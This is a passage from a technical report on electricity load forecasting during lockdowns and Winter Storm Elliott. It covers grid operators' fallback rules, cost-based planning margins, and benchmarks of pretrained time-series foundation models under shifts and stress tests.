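Neural networks are harder to update than a few multipliers because training on new data can overwrite what they learned earlier. Continual learning methods try to prevent this problem, called catastrophic forgetting. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested one such method, FSNet, on 13 groups of buildings in Melbourne, which had some of the world's longest lockdowns. The table gives average errors for one group, whose load averaged 160 kWh per hour.

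| Method | Before lockdown (kWh) | First lockdown (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the load from a week earlier | 45.3 | 57.2 |
| LSTM, never updated | 18.0 | 180.3 |
| LSTM, updated after every observation | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| N-BEATS, never updated | 11.7 | 87.4 |
| N-BEATS, updated after every observation | 7.9 | 15.7 |
| FSNet | 5.8 | 13.6 |

During lockdown, the networks that were no longer trained did worse than a forecast that repeated the previous week's load. FSNet was the best method for 12 of the 13 groups. For nine groups, the best method's errors were largest before the lockdowns, because load varied less once the buildings had emptied.

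The comparison exaggerates the value of updating, since the networks were trained on only three months of data and would have encountered unfamiliar seasons even without a pandemic. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of memory, because FSNet has a different design from the other networks and was already more accurate before the first lockdown.

### Mobility data as a new input

Forecasters can correct a model by updating it based on its errors. They can also add the input it is missing, as PJM does with rooftop solar output. In a lockdown, the equivalent input is data on people's movements.

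*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* tests a correction based on mobility data from Apple and Google phones. The test covers 12 regions of the United States and Europe in the first half of May 2020. A network trained on data from 2018 and 2019 had an average error of 11.4% across the regions. Retraining it on data from mid-February to April lowered the average only to 11.3% and made the forecast worse in seven regions, including Boston, where the error rose from 6.6% to 15.3%. Adding mobility data brought the average down to 5.4%, and training several regions together, with some layers in common, brought it to 3.1%. Training regions together helped because a network can easily overfit ten weeks of data from one region. The networks trained on a single region's recent data, with or without mobility data, were already less accurate in the second test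 week than in the first.

*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports a similar contrast in New York City, where a neural network's error rose from 3.1% to 8.6% in lockdown. Fine-tuning left the error at 8.7%, while a correction based on mobility data reduced it to 5.3%. The same kind of correction based on electricity prices also reduced it, to 6.2%. Both corrections were fitted to lockdown errors, so part of the gain may have come from removing a steady bias, which almost any new input would have allowed.

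Mobility data have been useful outside lockdowns too. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) reports that mobile-network data improved forecasts by about 10% during France's energy-saving campaign of 2022–23. An index of people at work helped, but national figures on residents and tourists had no significant effect. In Melbourne, pedestrian counts improved the best forecast for only five of the 13 groups of buildings. For the group in the table, pedestrian counts and temperature each lowered FSNet's error, but using both together raised it. PJM could also have learned little from mobility data about how heaters respond to extreme cold.

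### When the correction does harm

A method that adapts quickly responds to temporary anomalies as readily as to lasting changes. Heidrich and colleagues forecast load partly from a typical daily profile that gives the latest day a weight of 30%. If an outage halves a factory's load on Tuesday, the profile for Wednesday is 15% too low. Models that use the load from a week earlier can repeat an anomaly a week later. In the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude noticed that 5 February had been unusual in each of the last three years, and lowered their forecast for it by up to about 4%. Before forecasting 12 February, they removed the same effect from the recorded load for 5 February so that the models wouldn't repeat it.

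A model that adapts fully to a new regime also forecasts poorly when the old one first returns. When Heidrich and colleagues added a sudden change to a consumer's load and reversed it some months later, the fast profile's errors peaked at both changes. A fixed profile's errors didn't peak at the reversal because it still described the original pattern. Over the whole year, the fast profile was still more accurate, with an error 0.60 times that of repeating last week's load, compared with 0.86 times for the fixed one. Heidrich and colleagues suggest saving the old profile and restoring it when the old pattern returns. Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, limit the problem by letting the filter change some coefficients while holding fixed those whose effects they don't expect to drift.

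The worst case is a correction that moves the forecast in the wrong direction, as PJM's holiday correction did before Christmas 2022. An automatic filter can make the same mistake. For example, a filter might update the multipliers θ₁ and θ₂ in the forecast θ₁ × ordinary load + θ₂ × extra load from extreme cold. On a mild holiday the extra load is zero, so a filter that treats the two multipliers as unrelated can't learn anything about θ₂. If load is below the forecast that day, the filter reduces θ₁ and leaves θ₂ unchanged. When the freeze arrives, the forecast is lower than it would have been without the update, even if θ₂ was already too small.

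### What to do with abnormal days in the training data

Lockdown data left in the training set can bias forecasts after the lockdown ends. If a model learns the average of three springs, one of them with a lockdown that cut load by 10%, it will forecast 3.3% too little for the next normal spring. Giving the lockdown days a tenth of the usual weight reduces this error to 0.5%. Leaving them out removes the bias, but the model then can't learn from them how to forecast another lockdown. A label, such as a yes-or-no lockdown input, lets the model learn from those days without biasing its normal forecasts, but someone has to set it correctly next time, and the next lockdown may not resemble the last.

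The better choice depends on the kind of shift. After a concept shift has ended, the old relation between inputs and load is valid again, so it makes sense to label or down-weight the abnormal days. If the new regime lasts, it makes sense to train on those days. Days from a storm like Elliott should get at least full weight, even if they look abnormal, because they are among the few that show how customers respond to extreme cold. Exponential forgetting weights data only by age, so it discounts a valuable cold winter as much as a finished lockdown of the same age.

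### An event that lasts one day

Adapting a forecast using a grid's own errors comes too late for a one-day event, as does an alarm based on forecast errors. It can only change forecasts for the following days, and usually makes them worse. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about extreme events in general, where informative data are scarce, outcomes may arrive late and rapid updates can be unstable. After a one-day event, an operator can skip the update or replace the recorded load, as the competition winners did.

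Errors from another grid may arrive in time to help, as Italy's did for France. During Elliott, the cold reached Texas before PJM's region, and ERCOT's forecast for 22 December was only 92% of the actual peak. On Friday 23 December, PJM settled its forecast for the next day at 121,723 MW. Dividing that by 0.92 gives about 132,300 MW, within 1% of the actual 131,113 MW. The match is this close partly by luck, since a software problem contributed to ERCOT's error and customers in the two regions may respond to cold differently. The direction of ERCOT's error is more useful than its size, because it suggested raising PJM's forecast when PJM's own errors on Friday morning suggested lowering it.

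## What should operators fall back on when the model cannot be trusted?

Forecasters have no time to learn from their errors during a two-day storm, so a grid operator needs a rule, set in advance, for what replaces or supplements the forecast. Staff can change the forecast by hand, switch to a second model, or schedule more power plants than the forecast suggests are needed. If power still runs short, operators call up reserves, declare an emergency, ask or pay customers to use less, and finally cut off power to some of them.

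### What triggers each fallback

| Fallback | Usual trigger | Example from Winter Storm Elliott |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the forecast by hand | Staff judgment | PJM added about 2,400 MW for 23 December |
| Second model | Staff conclude that the main forecast is wrong | ERCOT switched to vendors' forecasts |
| Committing more plants | Planned generation doesn't cover forecast load plus reserve, or severe weather makes the forecast doubtful | SPP committed plants up to two days ahead |
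| Calling up reserves | Generation falls behind load | PJM did this five times in two days |
| Emergency alert, level 1 | The operator has committed every available plant and doubts it can keep its reserves (in ERCOT, reserves drop below 2,300 MW) | PJM, from midnight on 24 December |
| Demand response | Reserves are running short | PJM, on both days |
| Public appeal | Supply problems are developing | PJM, shortly before midnight on 23 December |
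| Load shedding | No other step can restore the balance | TVA, Duke and others |

PJM worked through much of this list in one night. At 4:17 p.m. on 23 December, generation was about 1,000 MW short of load, and PJM called on running plants that could quickly raise their output. It needed this reserve for almost two hours, whereas most such calls since the start of 2021 had lasted ten minutes or less. PJM also borrowed up to 1,500 MW from systems in the northeast, but could count on that help for only 30 minutes at a time. At 5:30 p.m. it called on demand response and had plants run above their normal maximum, which added about 2,300 MW.

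At 7:30 the next morning, PJM told utilities to be ready to lower the voltage or shed load. Lowering the voltage would have cut load by about 1.3%, or 1,700 MW, and after that only load shedding would have remained. PJM had also considered ordering all available plants and demand response to run at once, but decided against it because that would have drained the pumped-storage reservoirs it was rationing and could have worsened network overloads.

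Measured reserves are a dependable trigger because they fall whether the forecast was too low or the plants have failed. But they give a few hours' warning at most, which is too little for plants that need a day's notice. Slow fallbacks need an earlier trigger, such as a temperature forecast. PJM's Cold Weather Alert uses one, and ERCOT issued its first notice of extreme cold on 16 December, six days before the storm arrived. An early trigger will sometimes raise a false alarm, but starting a plant unnecessarily costs far less than cutting off customers.

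### ERCOT's faulty forecast and its backup

ERCOT builds its main forecasting models itself, using software from Itron, and keeps two vendor-developed models as a backup. ERCOT (2023) traces the double-counted holidays of December 2022 to a new version of the software, which applied holidays to the forecast differently. If a holiday normally lowers load from 60,000 to 57,000 MW, a model with this fault forecasts 54,000 MW.

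The fault had no effect on ordinary working days, so accurate forecasts on those days could not have ruled it out. The upgrade went live twelve days after Thanksgiving, and the next major holiday was Christmas, which coincided with the coldest weather in Texas since Winter Storm Uri.

Staff saw that the forecasts for 23 and 24 December were "obviously too low" and switched to the vendors' models. Those forecasts were also too low, though ERCOT considers them better than the faulty ones. According to S&P Global, ERCOT forecaster Calvin Opheim said in a presentation that the backup system, from General Electric, was less accurate because it used a single weather provider. Relying on one provider was risky because the weather forecasts changed a lot from one run to the next.

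| Day | Forecast peak, made the day before (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error as a share of actual load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8.0% |
| 23 December | about 71,000 | 73,910 | 4% |
| 24 December | 64,614 | 65,570 | 1.5% |
| 25 December | 58,262 | 60,870 | 4.3% |

ERCOT blames the errors mainly on the upgrade, but the largest error came on 22 December, before the two days for which it reports double-counting. The cold front reached the major cities several hours early that day, which probably explains more of that error than the upgrade does.

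ERCOT's earlier load shedding had also left a gap in its data. Woodfin (2023) notes in *Review of Winter Storm Elliott* that ERCOT had no load data from weather that cold without load shedding. The recorded peak during Uri was 69,812 MW, but ERCOT estimates that demand would have reached 76,819 MW if it had not cut customers off. A model trained on the recorded figure would underestimate peak demand in extreme cold by about 7,000 MW.

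Itron disputed ERCOT's account. "This was not an issue with the software," its director of forecasting solutions, Frank Monforte, told S&P Global. He believed ERCOT had not had a chance to test the new features thoroughly and had therefore chosen other forecasts. The two accounts may be compatible, because a new way of handling holidays can work correctly by itself and still cause double-counting if the user's models already include a holiday adjustment. Neither company has published enough detail to settle the question. Rerunning a few past Christmases on the new version would probably have exposed the problem either way.

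ERCOT has since decided to include holidays and other unusual days in its tests of software upgrades. It also plans to buy a new external forecast and more weather models, and to develop load models for extreme cold.

The dispute matters beyond Texas because Itron's software forecasts about 65% of peak load across nine North American grid operators. Operators sharing the software can use different data and settings, so their forecasts can differ. But a fault in a new version could lower several neighbors' forecasts at once, and each might then count on the others for power they didn't have. Operators could reduce this risk by installing upgrades at different times.

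A backup is most useful when its errors are independent of the main model's. Suppose each model has an error above 5% on 2% of days. If the errors are independent, both models fail on 0.04% of days, or about once in seven years. If both rely on the same weather forecast and the same three years of load data, most of their failures may fall on the same days, up to seven a year. An operator can check how often the models fail together by running the backup alongside the main model every day and comparing their errors, especially on holidays and in extreme weather. ERCOT's backup did not use the faulty holiday calculation, but a wrong weather forecast could still affect it.

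### Did staff adjustments help?

The 2,400 MW that PJM's staff added to the forecast for 23 December was a change in the right direction, but it removed only about a fifth of the error. Slides by Sotkiewicz track the forecast for 6 p.m. on 23 December as the hour approached:

| When PJM made the forecast | Forecast for 6 p.m. (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December, 5:45 a.m. | 123,499 | −9.3% |
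| 22 December, 11:45 a.m. | 125,821 | −7.6% |
| 23 December, 11:45 a.m. | 125,475 | −7.9% |
| 23 December, 5:45 p.m. | 130,409 | −4.3% |

The forecast became slightly worse in the 24 hours after noon on 22 December. It was substantially higher only 15 minutes before the hour, and even then it was more than 4% too low.

ERCOT instead responded to its doubts about the forecast by deliberately preparing for more demand than its models projected. Woodfin reports that, because of this preparation, the low forecasts had no effect on reliability. Reserves never fell below 4,052 MW. Preparing for extra demand is a more robust use of judgment than correcting the forecast, because staff need to know only that the forecast may be far too low, not the exact load. However, ERCOT's preparation may not have been decisive, since market participants had committed most of the plants themselves.

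The evidence on manual adjustments is mixed. PJM's staff reduced forecast error at the start of the lockdowns, but their revision for 24 December 2022 increased it, and the winners of the post-lockdown competition would have done slightly better without their adjustments. FERC found that operators who understood their load forecasts and took part in making them did somewhat better in Elliott than those who treated them as a "black box". That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of manual adjustments, because such operators may also have had better models. An operator can measure the effect by saving each forecast before staff change it and later comparing both versions with the actual load.

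### How much extra capacity to plan for

An operator who doubts the forecast can plan for more load than it predicts. How much more depends on what errors cost. Let c_u be the cost of each megawatt of shortage and c_o the cost of each megawatt of surplus. Planning for one more megawatt saves c_u if load turns out to be above the plan and wastes c_o if it doesn't. The extra megawatt is therefore worth having as long as:

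c_u × P(load > plan) > c_o × P(load ≤ plan)

The two sides are equal when the probability that load stays within the plan is:

τ = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If a shortage costs 20 times as much as a surplus, τ is 20/21, or about 95%. The operator should then plan for the 95th percentile of load instead of the average. The next table shows the margin this requires above a forecast of 130,000 MW, assuming errors follow a bell curve centered on zero.

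| Cost of shortage relative to surplus | Percentile to plan for | Margin if errors have a standard deviation of 2% | Margin if it is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 83rd | 2,500 MW | 7,500 MW |
| 20 times | 95th | 4,300 MW | 13,000 MW |
| 200 times | 99.5th | 6,700 MW | 20,100 MW |

Tripling the typical error triples the margin, while raising the cost of a shortage from 20 to 200 times that of a surplus increases the margin by only about half. Underestimating the uncertainty can therefore do more harm than a rough guess about costs. An operator who assumes a typical error of 2% when the true figure is 6% will hold a margin of 4,300 MW and expect a shortage on 5% of such days, when the actual probability is 29%.

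The rule also assumes that every megawatt of shortage costs the same, but the first few thousand may only use up reserves, while later ones may force the operator to cut off customers. The operator should therefore use a higher percentile to protect customers than to protect reserves.

SPP adjusts its margin to the weather. According to FERC, a team at the operator sorts past errors in load forecasts, wind forecasts and plant availability, and identifies the weather that accompanied them. For each hour of the next seven days, it then estimates how large the errors could be and how likely they are to coincide. Dispatchers see a scenario with even odds, a 90% scenario and a 99.5% scenario. If even the first has a shortfall, the system will probably run short. SPP uses these results to commit slow-starting plants early. But the estimates come from past errors, so an unprecedented storm can cause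 larger errors than the team estimated.

ERCOT took a similar approach to wind and solar power on 22 December. Its meteorologists thought the usual forecasts might be too high, so it switched from the median forecast to a lower one that output should exceed 80% of the time. By the cost rule, this would be the right choice if a shortage cost four times as much as a surplus. The lower wind forecast was too low, but the median would have been slightly too high for that evening's peak. The lower solar forecast was still too high, but by less than the median. ERCOT returned to its normal forecasts on 24 December, after the highest loads had passed.

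When shortages cost more than surpluses, the most accurate forecast doesn't always produce the cheapest plan. Suppose one forecast is always 1,000 MW too low, another is always 3,000 MW too high, and operators plan for exactly the forecast load. If each megawatt of shortage costs 20 units and each megawatt of surplus costs 1, the low forecast costs 20,000 units and the high one costs 3,000, even though the high one's error is three times as large.

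Giannakis, Bachoumis and Zacharatos (2026), in *Bridging the Development–Production Gap in Industrial Energy Management Systems*, found that lower forecast error did not necessarily lead to better schedules for running a battery and charging forklifts at a warehouse with solar panels. They used a test based on maximum mean discrepancy to find periods when conditions had shifted. They then compared six scheduling methods by their optimality gap, which measures how far a schedule falls short of the best possible one.

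Continual learning that reused some old data cut the gap by up to 83% when critical loads shifted. The best method overall was a form of robust optimization, which chooses a schedule that performs well across a range of possible outcomes. Its gap was 87% smaller than that of the standard method, which makes a forecast and then optimizes for it. This supports judging a forecast by the decisions it leads to, but the size of the gain may not carry over to a grid, because a warehouse can draw on the grid when its plan fails, while a grid operator has fewer alternatives.

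### When one storm also disables the fallbacks

PJM had scheduled about 31,000 MW of generation above its forecast peak for 23 December. The forecast error and plant failures used up nearly all of that margin, even though it was more than twice the 13,000 MW in the table for 6% errors. A margin based only on load errors does not allow for plant failures, and the cold that raises demand can also freeze equipment and interrupt gas supplies.

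Treating large forecast errors and plant failures as independent makes a day with both look far too rare. Suppose load is far above the forecast on 1% of days and a quarter of the plants fail on 1% of days. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If the same storms cause both, they could coincide on three or four days a year. Operators can't detect this link in data from ordinary days, because forecast errors and plant failures may be almost unrelated until severe cold arrives.

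A rough calculation suggests that planning for the plant failures seen in similar weather would have given PJM grounds to prepare for a shortage, even without knowing that its load forecast was wrong. The outage rate had reached 22% in the polar vortex of 2014. At that rate, a fleet of about 190,000 MW would have had 41,800 MW out of service, about 28,400 MW more than was already out early on 23 December. That would have reduced PJM's 158,000 MW to about 130,000 MW, only 3,000 MW above the forecast peak.

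Imports had the same weakness. FERC found that every winter peak from the central plains to the Atlantic came within the same 36 hours. Some operators had planned to buy power from neighbors in a severe winter, but most of those neighbors were in an emergency too. PJM exported power to TVA and Duke, then had to stop most exports to protect its own supply.

Even the Louisville system and Santee Cooper, the two that add a margin to their load forecasts, had to shed load during the storm. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) opened an investigation into why the Louisville system had to do so. A better load forecast can't replace failed power plants or imports that neighbors have cut off.

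In Texas, reserves held up even though ERCOT's load forecast for 22 December was as inaccurate as PJM's worst. Outages peaked at almost 20,000 MW, but about 12,000 MW was already out when the day began. Before Elliott, ERCOT had inspected 255 generating sites for winter readiness, and only four of them had weather-related outages. It had also begun paying some gas plants to keep 48 hours of fuel on site, so they could run when pipelines restricted deliveries. Large electricity users such as bitcoin mines cut their load from 1,530 to 130 MW, mostly in response to high prices.

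Uri had been far worse, with ERCOT outages averaging 34,000 MW for more than two days, according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022). Better preparation probably explains part of the improvement, but the weather was also milder during Elliott, with a low of 11°F in Dallas compared with −2°F during Uri. Stored fuel and protection against freezing make plants less likely to fail in the cold, which adding another gas plant on the same pipeline does not do.

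### What investigators recommended, and what followed

Some operators' load forecasts were too low in four of the last five extreme cold events. FERC concluded that "these scenarios should no longer be unexpected" and made four recommendations on grid operations.

- Operators should consider assessing risks and committing plants several days ahead. They should allow for errors in the load forecast, plants without fuel and cold that affects several regions at once. They should also pay plants for preparing, even if those plants never run.
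- Operators should study what drives demand in extreme cold and why past forecasts were too low, and share the methods that work. FERC considers smart-meter data combined with AI a promising way to do this.
- Planners in neighboring regions should jointly study cold that hits all of them, including whether the imports they count on would arrive.
- Experts should investigate how close the eastern grid came to automatic load shedding. Its frequency fell to 59.936 Hz on the morning of 24 December, below the lower limit of 59.95 Hz.

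Committing plants early would also reveal some failures before the coldest hours. In PJM's region, 70.5% of plants that had not run for at least four weeks had an outage during Elliott, compared with 45.5% of those that had run more recently. Early starts might not close the whole gap, because plants that rarely run may also be older or in worse condition. SPP committed some gas plants early so they could buy fuel before the holiday weekend, but it needed much more gas-fired capacity than those plants could supply.

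PJM told its members in October 2023 that it was preparing to carry out the recommendations. It had also made 30 of its own, and its *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) records that PJM and its stakeholders adopted all of them as action items. For the following winter, PJM adjusted its short-term forecasting to better account for trends in extreme weather. It also got FERC's approval for generators to update their day-ahead operating limits in real time. During Elliott, PJM often learned that a plant was unavailable only after calling on it. Real-time updates could help, but they depend on plant owners recognizing and reporting problems before PJM needs the power.

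## Do large pretrained forecasting models cope better, and how can that be tested beforehand?

A grid operator's own records contain few severe storms and only one period of pandemic lockdowns. A time-series foundation model might make up for that shortage, because its developers have already trained it on many unrelated series.

### Forecasting without local training data

Developers train large forecasting models on stretches of traffic counts, sales, weather records and other time series. They hide the end of each stretch and adjust the model until it predicts the hidden part well. Chronos, a widely used model of this type, converts values into tokens and predicts the next token, much as a language model predicts the next word. Za'ter and Hodge (2026) report in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* that Google's TimesFM was trained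 on 100 billion data points.

An operator supplies the recent load, known as the context, and the model forecasts how the series will continue. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting because nobody re-estimates the model's parameters for the new series. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a study of cloud computing, argues that such a model has "no fitted parameters to become stale". The model has no parameters fitted to local data, but its pretrained parameters are also fixed, and they reflect the patterns that were common in its training data.

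Chronos-2 also rescales the context. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, forecasts on that scale and then reverses the steps. TimesFM does something similar. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, show what this implies for a forecaster f with context x:

f(ax + b) = a × f(x) + b, for any a > 0 and any b

Once the whole context comes from a lockdown that cuts load by 10% in every hour, the forecast also falls by 10% and the percentage error stays the same. In the first days, though, most of the context is still normal load. Rescaling also can't correct a change in the daily pattern, such as a later morning peak.

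Some evidence suggests that pretrained models adapt. In *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 at first missed a sudden drop in a series and then adjusted, while XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, did not. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer, the network design behind most of these models, can in principle detect a regime change from its context. It also reports that a pretrained model forecast infectious disease and market volatility better when given information about when the change happened. Like the "break" in the French Kalman filter, this method requires someone to know the date of the change.

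A storm is harder to handle because load gives no sign of a cold front before it arrives. TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and a fourth model, TiRex, forecast from past load alone, so on 22 December 2022 they would have had no information about the coming freeze. Chronos-2 accepts temperature forecasts, but its context holds at most 8,192 values, or 341 days of hourly data, so on 23 December it would not have reached back to the previous Christmas.

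### Two tests on electricity load

*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compared these four models with four neural networks trained from scratch. It used three datasets, each with five years of hourly data: New England (2015–2019), an anonymous North American utility (1987–1991) and California (2021–2025). About three and a half years of each dataset were used for training, six months for validation and the last year for testing. The table gives the average day-ahead error (MAPE) when the models had no information about the next day's weather.

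| Model | New England | Anonymous utility | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned on local data | 3.23% | 2.69% | 2.55% |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 3.44% | 2.86% | 2.72% |
| Moirai 2.0, zero-shot | 3.52% | 3.06% | 2.85% |
| TimesFM 2.5, zero-shot | 3.91% | 3.38% | 3.27% |
| TiRex, zero-shot | 4.03% | 3.73% | 3.27% |
| TimesNet, trained from scratch | 4.02% | 3.14% | 3.08% |
| PatchTST, trained from scratch | 4.20% | 4.21% | 3.44% |
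| DLinear, trained from scratch | 4.34% | 4.18% | 3.76% |
| Informer, trained from scratch | 4.36% | 3.64% | 3.87% |

Chronos-2 had the lowest error on every grid, even without local training. The comparison favors the pretrained models somewhat, because the team tried several context lengths for each of them and kept the best, while the other networks always received one week of context.

The team then gave Chronos-2 and TimesNet the next day's inputs, first with exact values and then with random errors added. At a noise level of 1, the errors were as large as those of a simple statistical forecast of the same input.

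| Next day's inputs | New England: Chronos-2 zero-shot | New England: Chronos-2 fine-tuned | New England: TimesNet | California: Chronos-2 zero-shot | California: Chronos-2 fine-tuned | California: TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44% | 3.23% | 4.02% | 2.72% | 2.55% | 3.08% |
| Exact | 1.92% | 1.67% | 1.91% | 2.47% | 2.13% | 2.40% |
| Noise level 1 | 2.80% | 2.46% | 2.19% | 3.25% | 2.60% | 2.50% |
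| Noise level 5 | 9.14% | 7.29% | 5.17% | 5.65% | 3.75% | 3.72% |

In California, adding noise level 1 to the next-day inputs made Chronos-2 less accurate than it was without those inputs, while TimesNet still benefited from them. The inputs included more than temperatures. New England's included the operator's demand forecast, and California's included wind and solar output. The noise was independent from hour to hour, so the test doesn't cover errors that run in the same direction for many hours, as happens when a cold front arrives early, as it did in Texas during Elliott.

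Za'ter and Hodge judged zero-shot forecasts in Texas much less favorably. They trained on ERCOT data from 2017 and tested on months from 2018, using older models than Kaljevic and colleagues did. They averaged errors over ERCOT's load zones and expressed them as a share of peak load, so the errors look smaller than they would as MAPE.

| Model | Zero-shot | Trained on 20% of 2017 | Trained on all of 2017 |
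|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 7.8% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 9.2% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Moirai-L | 8.9% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Tiny Time Mixer | 12.3% | 5.3% | 3.1% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, from scratch | – | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| LSTM, from scratch | – | 9.2% | 3.8% |

Short contexts may explain much of the gap between the two studies. The Texas data came in five-minute steps, so TimesFM's limit of 512 values covered less than two days, too little to compare a Monday with the previous Monday. In the table, pretraining also appears to help most when local data are scarce. TimesFM's error was 4 percentage points below the LSTM's with 20% of a year of data, about ten weeks, but only 1 point below with the full year. An operator would have about that much new data ten weeks into a lockdown, although this test used data from normal conditions.

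Neither study reports errors for extreme periods separately, and none of the test periods includes the 2020 lockdowns, Uri or Elliott. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia, 2026) does report them separately, using ERCOT test data from 2024 and 2025 that include an Arctic outbreak, a heat dome and a December cold snap. Its combination of two neural networks had an average error of 1.18% overall and 2.07% on 142 extreme events. But it forecast only the next hour, when most of the effect of a cold front is already visible in the load, and the study included no foundation model. The team also identified the events by their unusual load, which is possible only afterwards.

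Two other studies suggest that Chronos-2 has trouble with extremes. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) finds it accurate in general but weak on rare events and long horizons, with larger errors on the load of whole transmission grids. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) finds that heat demand in two German cities rose above the top of Chronos-2's predicted range too often.

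### Why accuracy on past data is weak evidence

Extreme days are too few to affect an average much. Debnath and Mia counted heatwaves and cold snaps that lasted at least three days, using the hottest and coldest 5% of days as thresholds. These made up 6.2–9.8% of test hours on five grids, but days like 23 December 2022 are far rarer. Suppose one model has an error of 2.0% on ordinary days and 15% on two storm days a year, while another has errors of 2.1% and 5%. Their yearly averages are 2.07% and 2.12%, so a ranking by average error would favour the model that does much worse in storms.

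A foundation model may also have been trained on the data used to test it, a problem known as contamination. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) traced 401 data sets through 22 models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. Some models were trained on a collection of Australian electricity demand data that was also used as supposedly new test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Overlaps are hard to find when data sets are renamed, and one electricity data set circulates under at least three names.

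Contamination can also be indirect. Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on seven stock indices and other series, then had it forecast the S&P 500, which was not in its training data, through the 2020 crash. When the training data for the other indices ran to the end of 2020 instead of 2019, the average error up to 1 May was 12% lower. Later in the year the two versions did equally well. A load model trained on Italian data from all of 2020 could gain a similar advantage in a test on the French lockdown, an advantage no forecaster had at the time.

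The effect of direct contamination may be small. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026, *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*) compared rain gauges in Chronos's training data with nearby gauges outside it. Chronos did no better on the gauges it had trained on, and after adjusting for difficulty, they estimated that any advantage was below about 5–6%. They also added copies of series to the training data of several models. Most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before they forecast a copied series noticeably better, whereas Chronos's original training covers each day of the rain records about once. TimesFM also learned from near-copies and blends. The result covers one kind of data, and the gauge comparison can't measure indirect contamination because neighboring gauges recorded the same storms.

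Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data recorded after the newest model's training ended. An operator can do this with its own load data, but it might wait years for that data to include a severe storm.

### Building a storm on purpose

*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) proposes constructing the missing cases. A tester starts with clean data X and applies a failure operator φ, an explicit rule for changing the data, with named parameters Θ. This produces the stressed input φ(X; Θ). The tester also changes the target if the event would have changed the outcome, then reports the error separately for each value of Θ instead of averaging across them.

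The parameters must meet four requirements. Experts must recognize them as real quantities, such as the length of a heatwave. Testers must be able to combine them, for example by adding a sensor failure to a surge in demand. They must describe a mechanism, not just a statistical change. Difficulty must also rise predictably as their values increase.

For a load example, take a Christmas Day in Texas at 5°C. Abubakkar and colleagues give a curve for ERCOT's load in MW at temperatures T below 18.5°C:

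D(T) = 47.2T² − 1,560.6T + 51,230

The failure operator lowers the temperature by *d* degrees and sets the load to 0.95 × D(5 − *d*), which assumes that the holiday cuts load by 5%. The hypothetical model under test was trained on temperatures down to 0°C, and below that it extends the curve as a straight line. The last column changes a second parameter. People stay at home with the heating on, so the holiday no longer reduces load.

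| Temperature drop | Temperature | Load (MW) | Forecast (MW) | Forecast too low by | Too low by, without the holiday reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 5°C | 42,400 | 42,400 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 5°C | 0°C | 48,700 | 48,700 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 10°C | −5°C | 57,200 | 56,100 | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 15°C | −10°C | 68,000 | 63,500 | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| 20°C | −15°C | 81,000 | 70,900 | 12.5% | 16.8% |

With the usual holiday reduction, the error exceeds 3% when the temperature drops by about 11°C. An operator could use that figure as a trigger for committing extra plants. However, the "true" loads are only as accurate as the curve. The coldest hour in Abubakkar and colleagues' data was −14.2°C, so the last row is also an extrapolation. Their data also include Uri, when load shedding kept recorded demand below what customers wanted.

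A severity scale must also measure something that affects the model. Bishi and colleagues scored shifts in three traffic data sets by how far the distribution of readings moved. In one data set, weekends had the smallest measured shift, yet Chronos-2's error was 29% higher than on weekdays. Off-peak hours had the largest shift, but Chronos-2's error fell by a third. Rescaling the readings removes much of what the distance measures, such as a change in the average level. On those weekends, a plain historical average beat both Chronos-2 and TimesFM, so the team's best fix for the pretrained models was to use the calendar to switch to that average on weekends.

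*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu, Xue and two colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on four kinds of fault at five levels of difficulty. TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error on clean data, 0.52, but averaged 163 under faults. An LSTM's error rose only from 0.73 to 0.78. The faults altered the input history but not the outcome to predict, so a model that followed an apparent new regime was always wrong. Repeating the last value also did badly, with an error of 130. The benchmark is a good test for broken sensors, but it doesn't show how well foundation models would handle a lockdown, when the new level is real and a model should follow it.

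*Position* (2026), which argues against universal forecasting models, suggests counting the time steps after a lasting change until the error returns to its earlier level. This measure would suit a lockdown better than a two-day storm.

### Can invented scenarios anticipate real ones?

Zhao, Xu and Xue discuss the objection that larger training sets will eventually include enough disasters to make stress tests unnecessary. They reply that the next failure may differ from all past ones, and that success on old disasters can't show whether a model learned the mechanism or memorized the event. Their reply is sound for a cold front on a holiday, because local heating matters and storms in other regions may be a poor guide.

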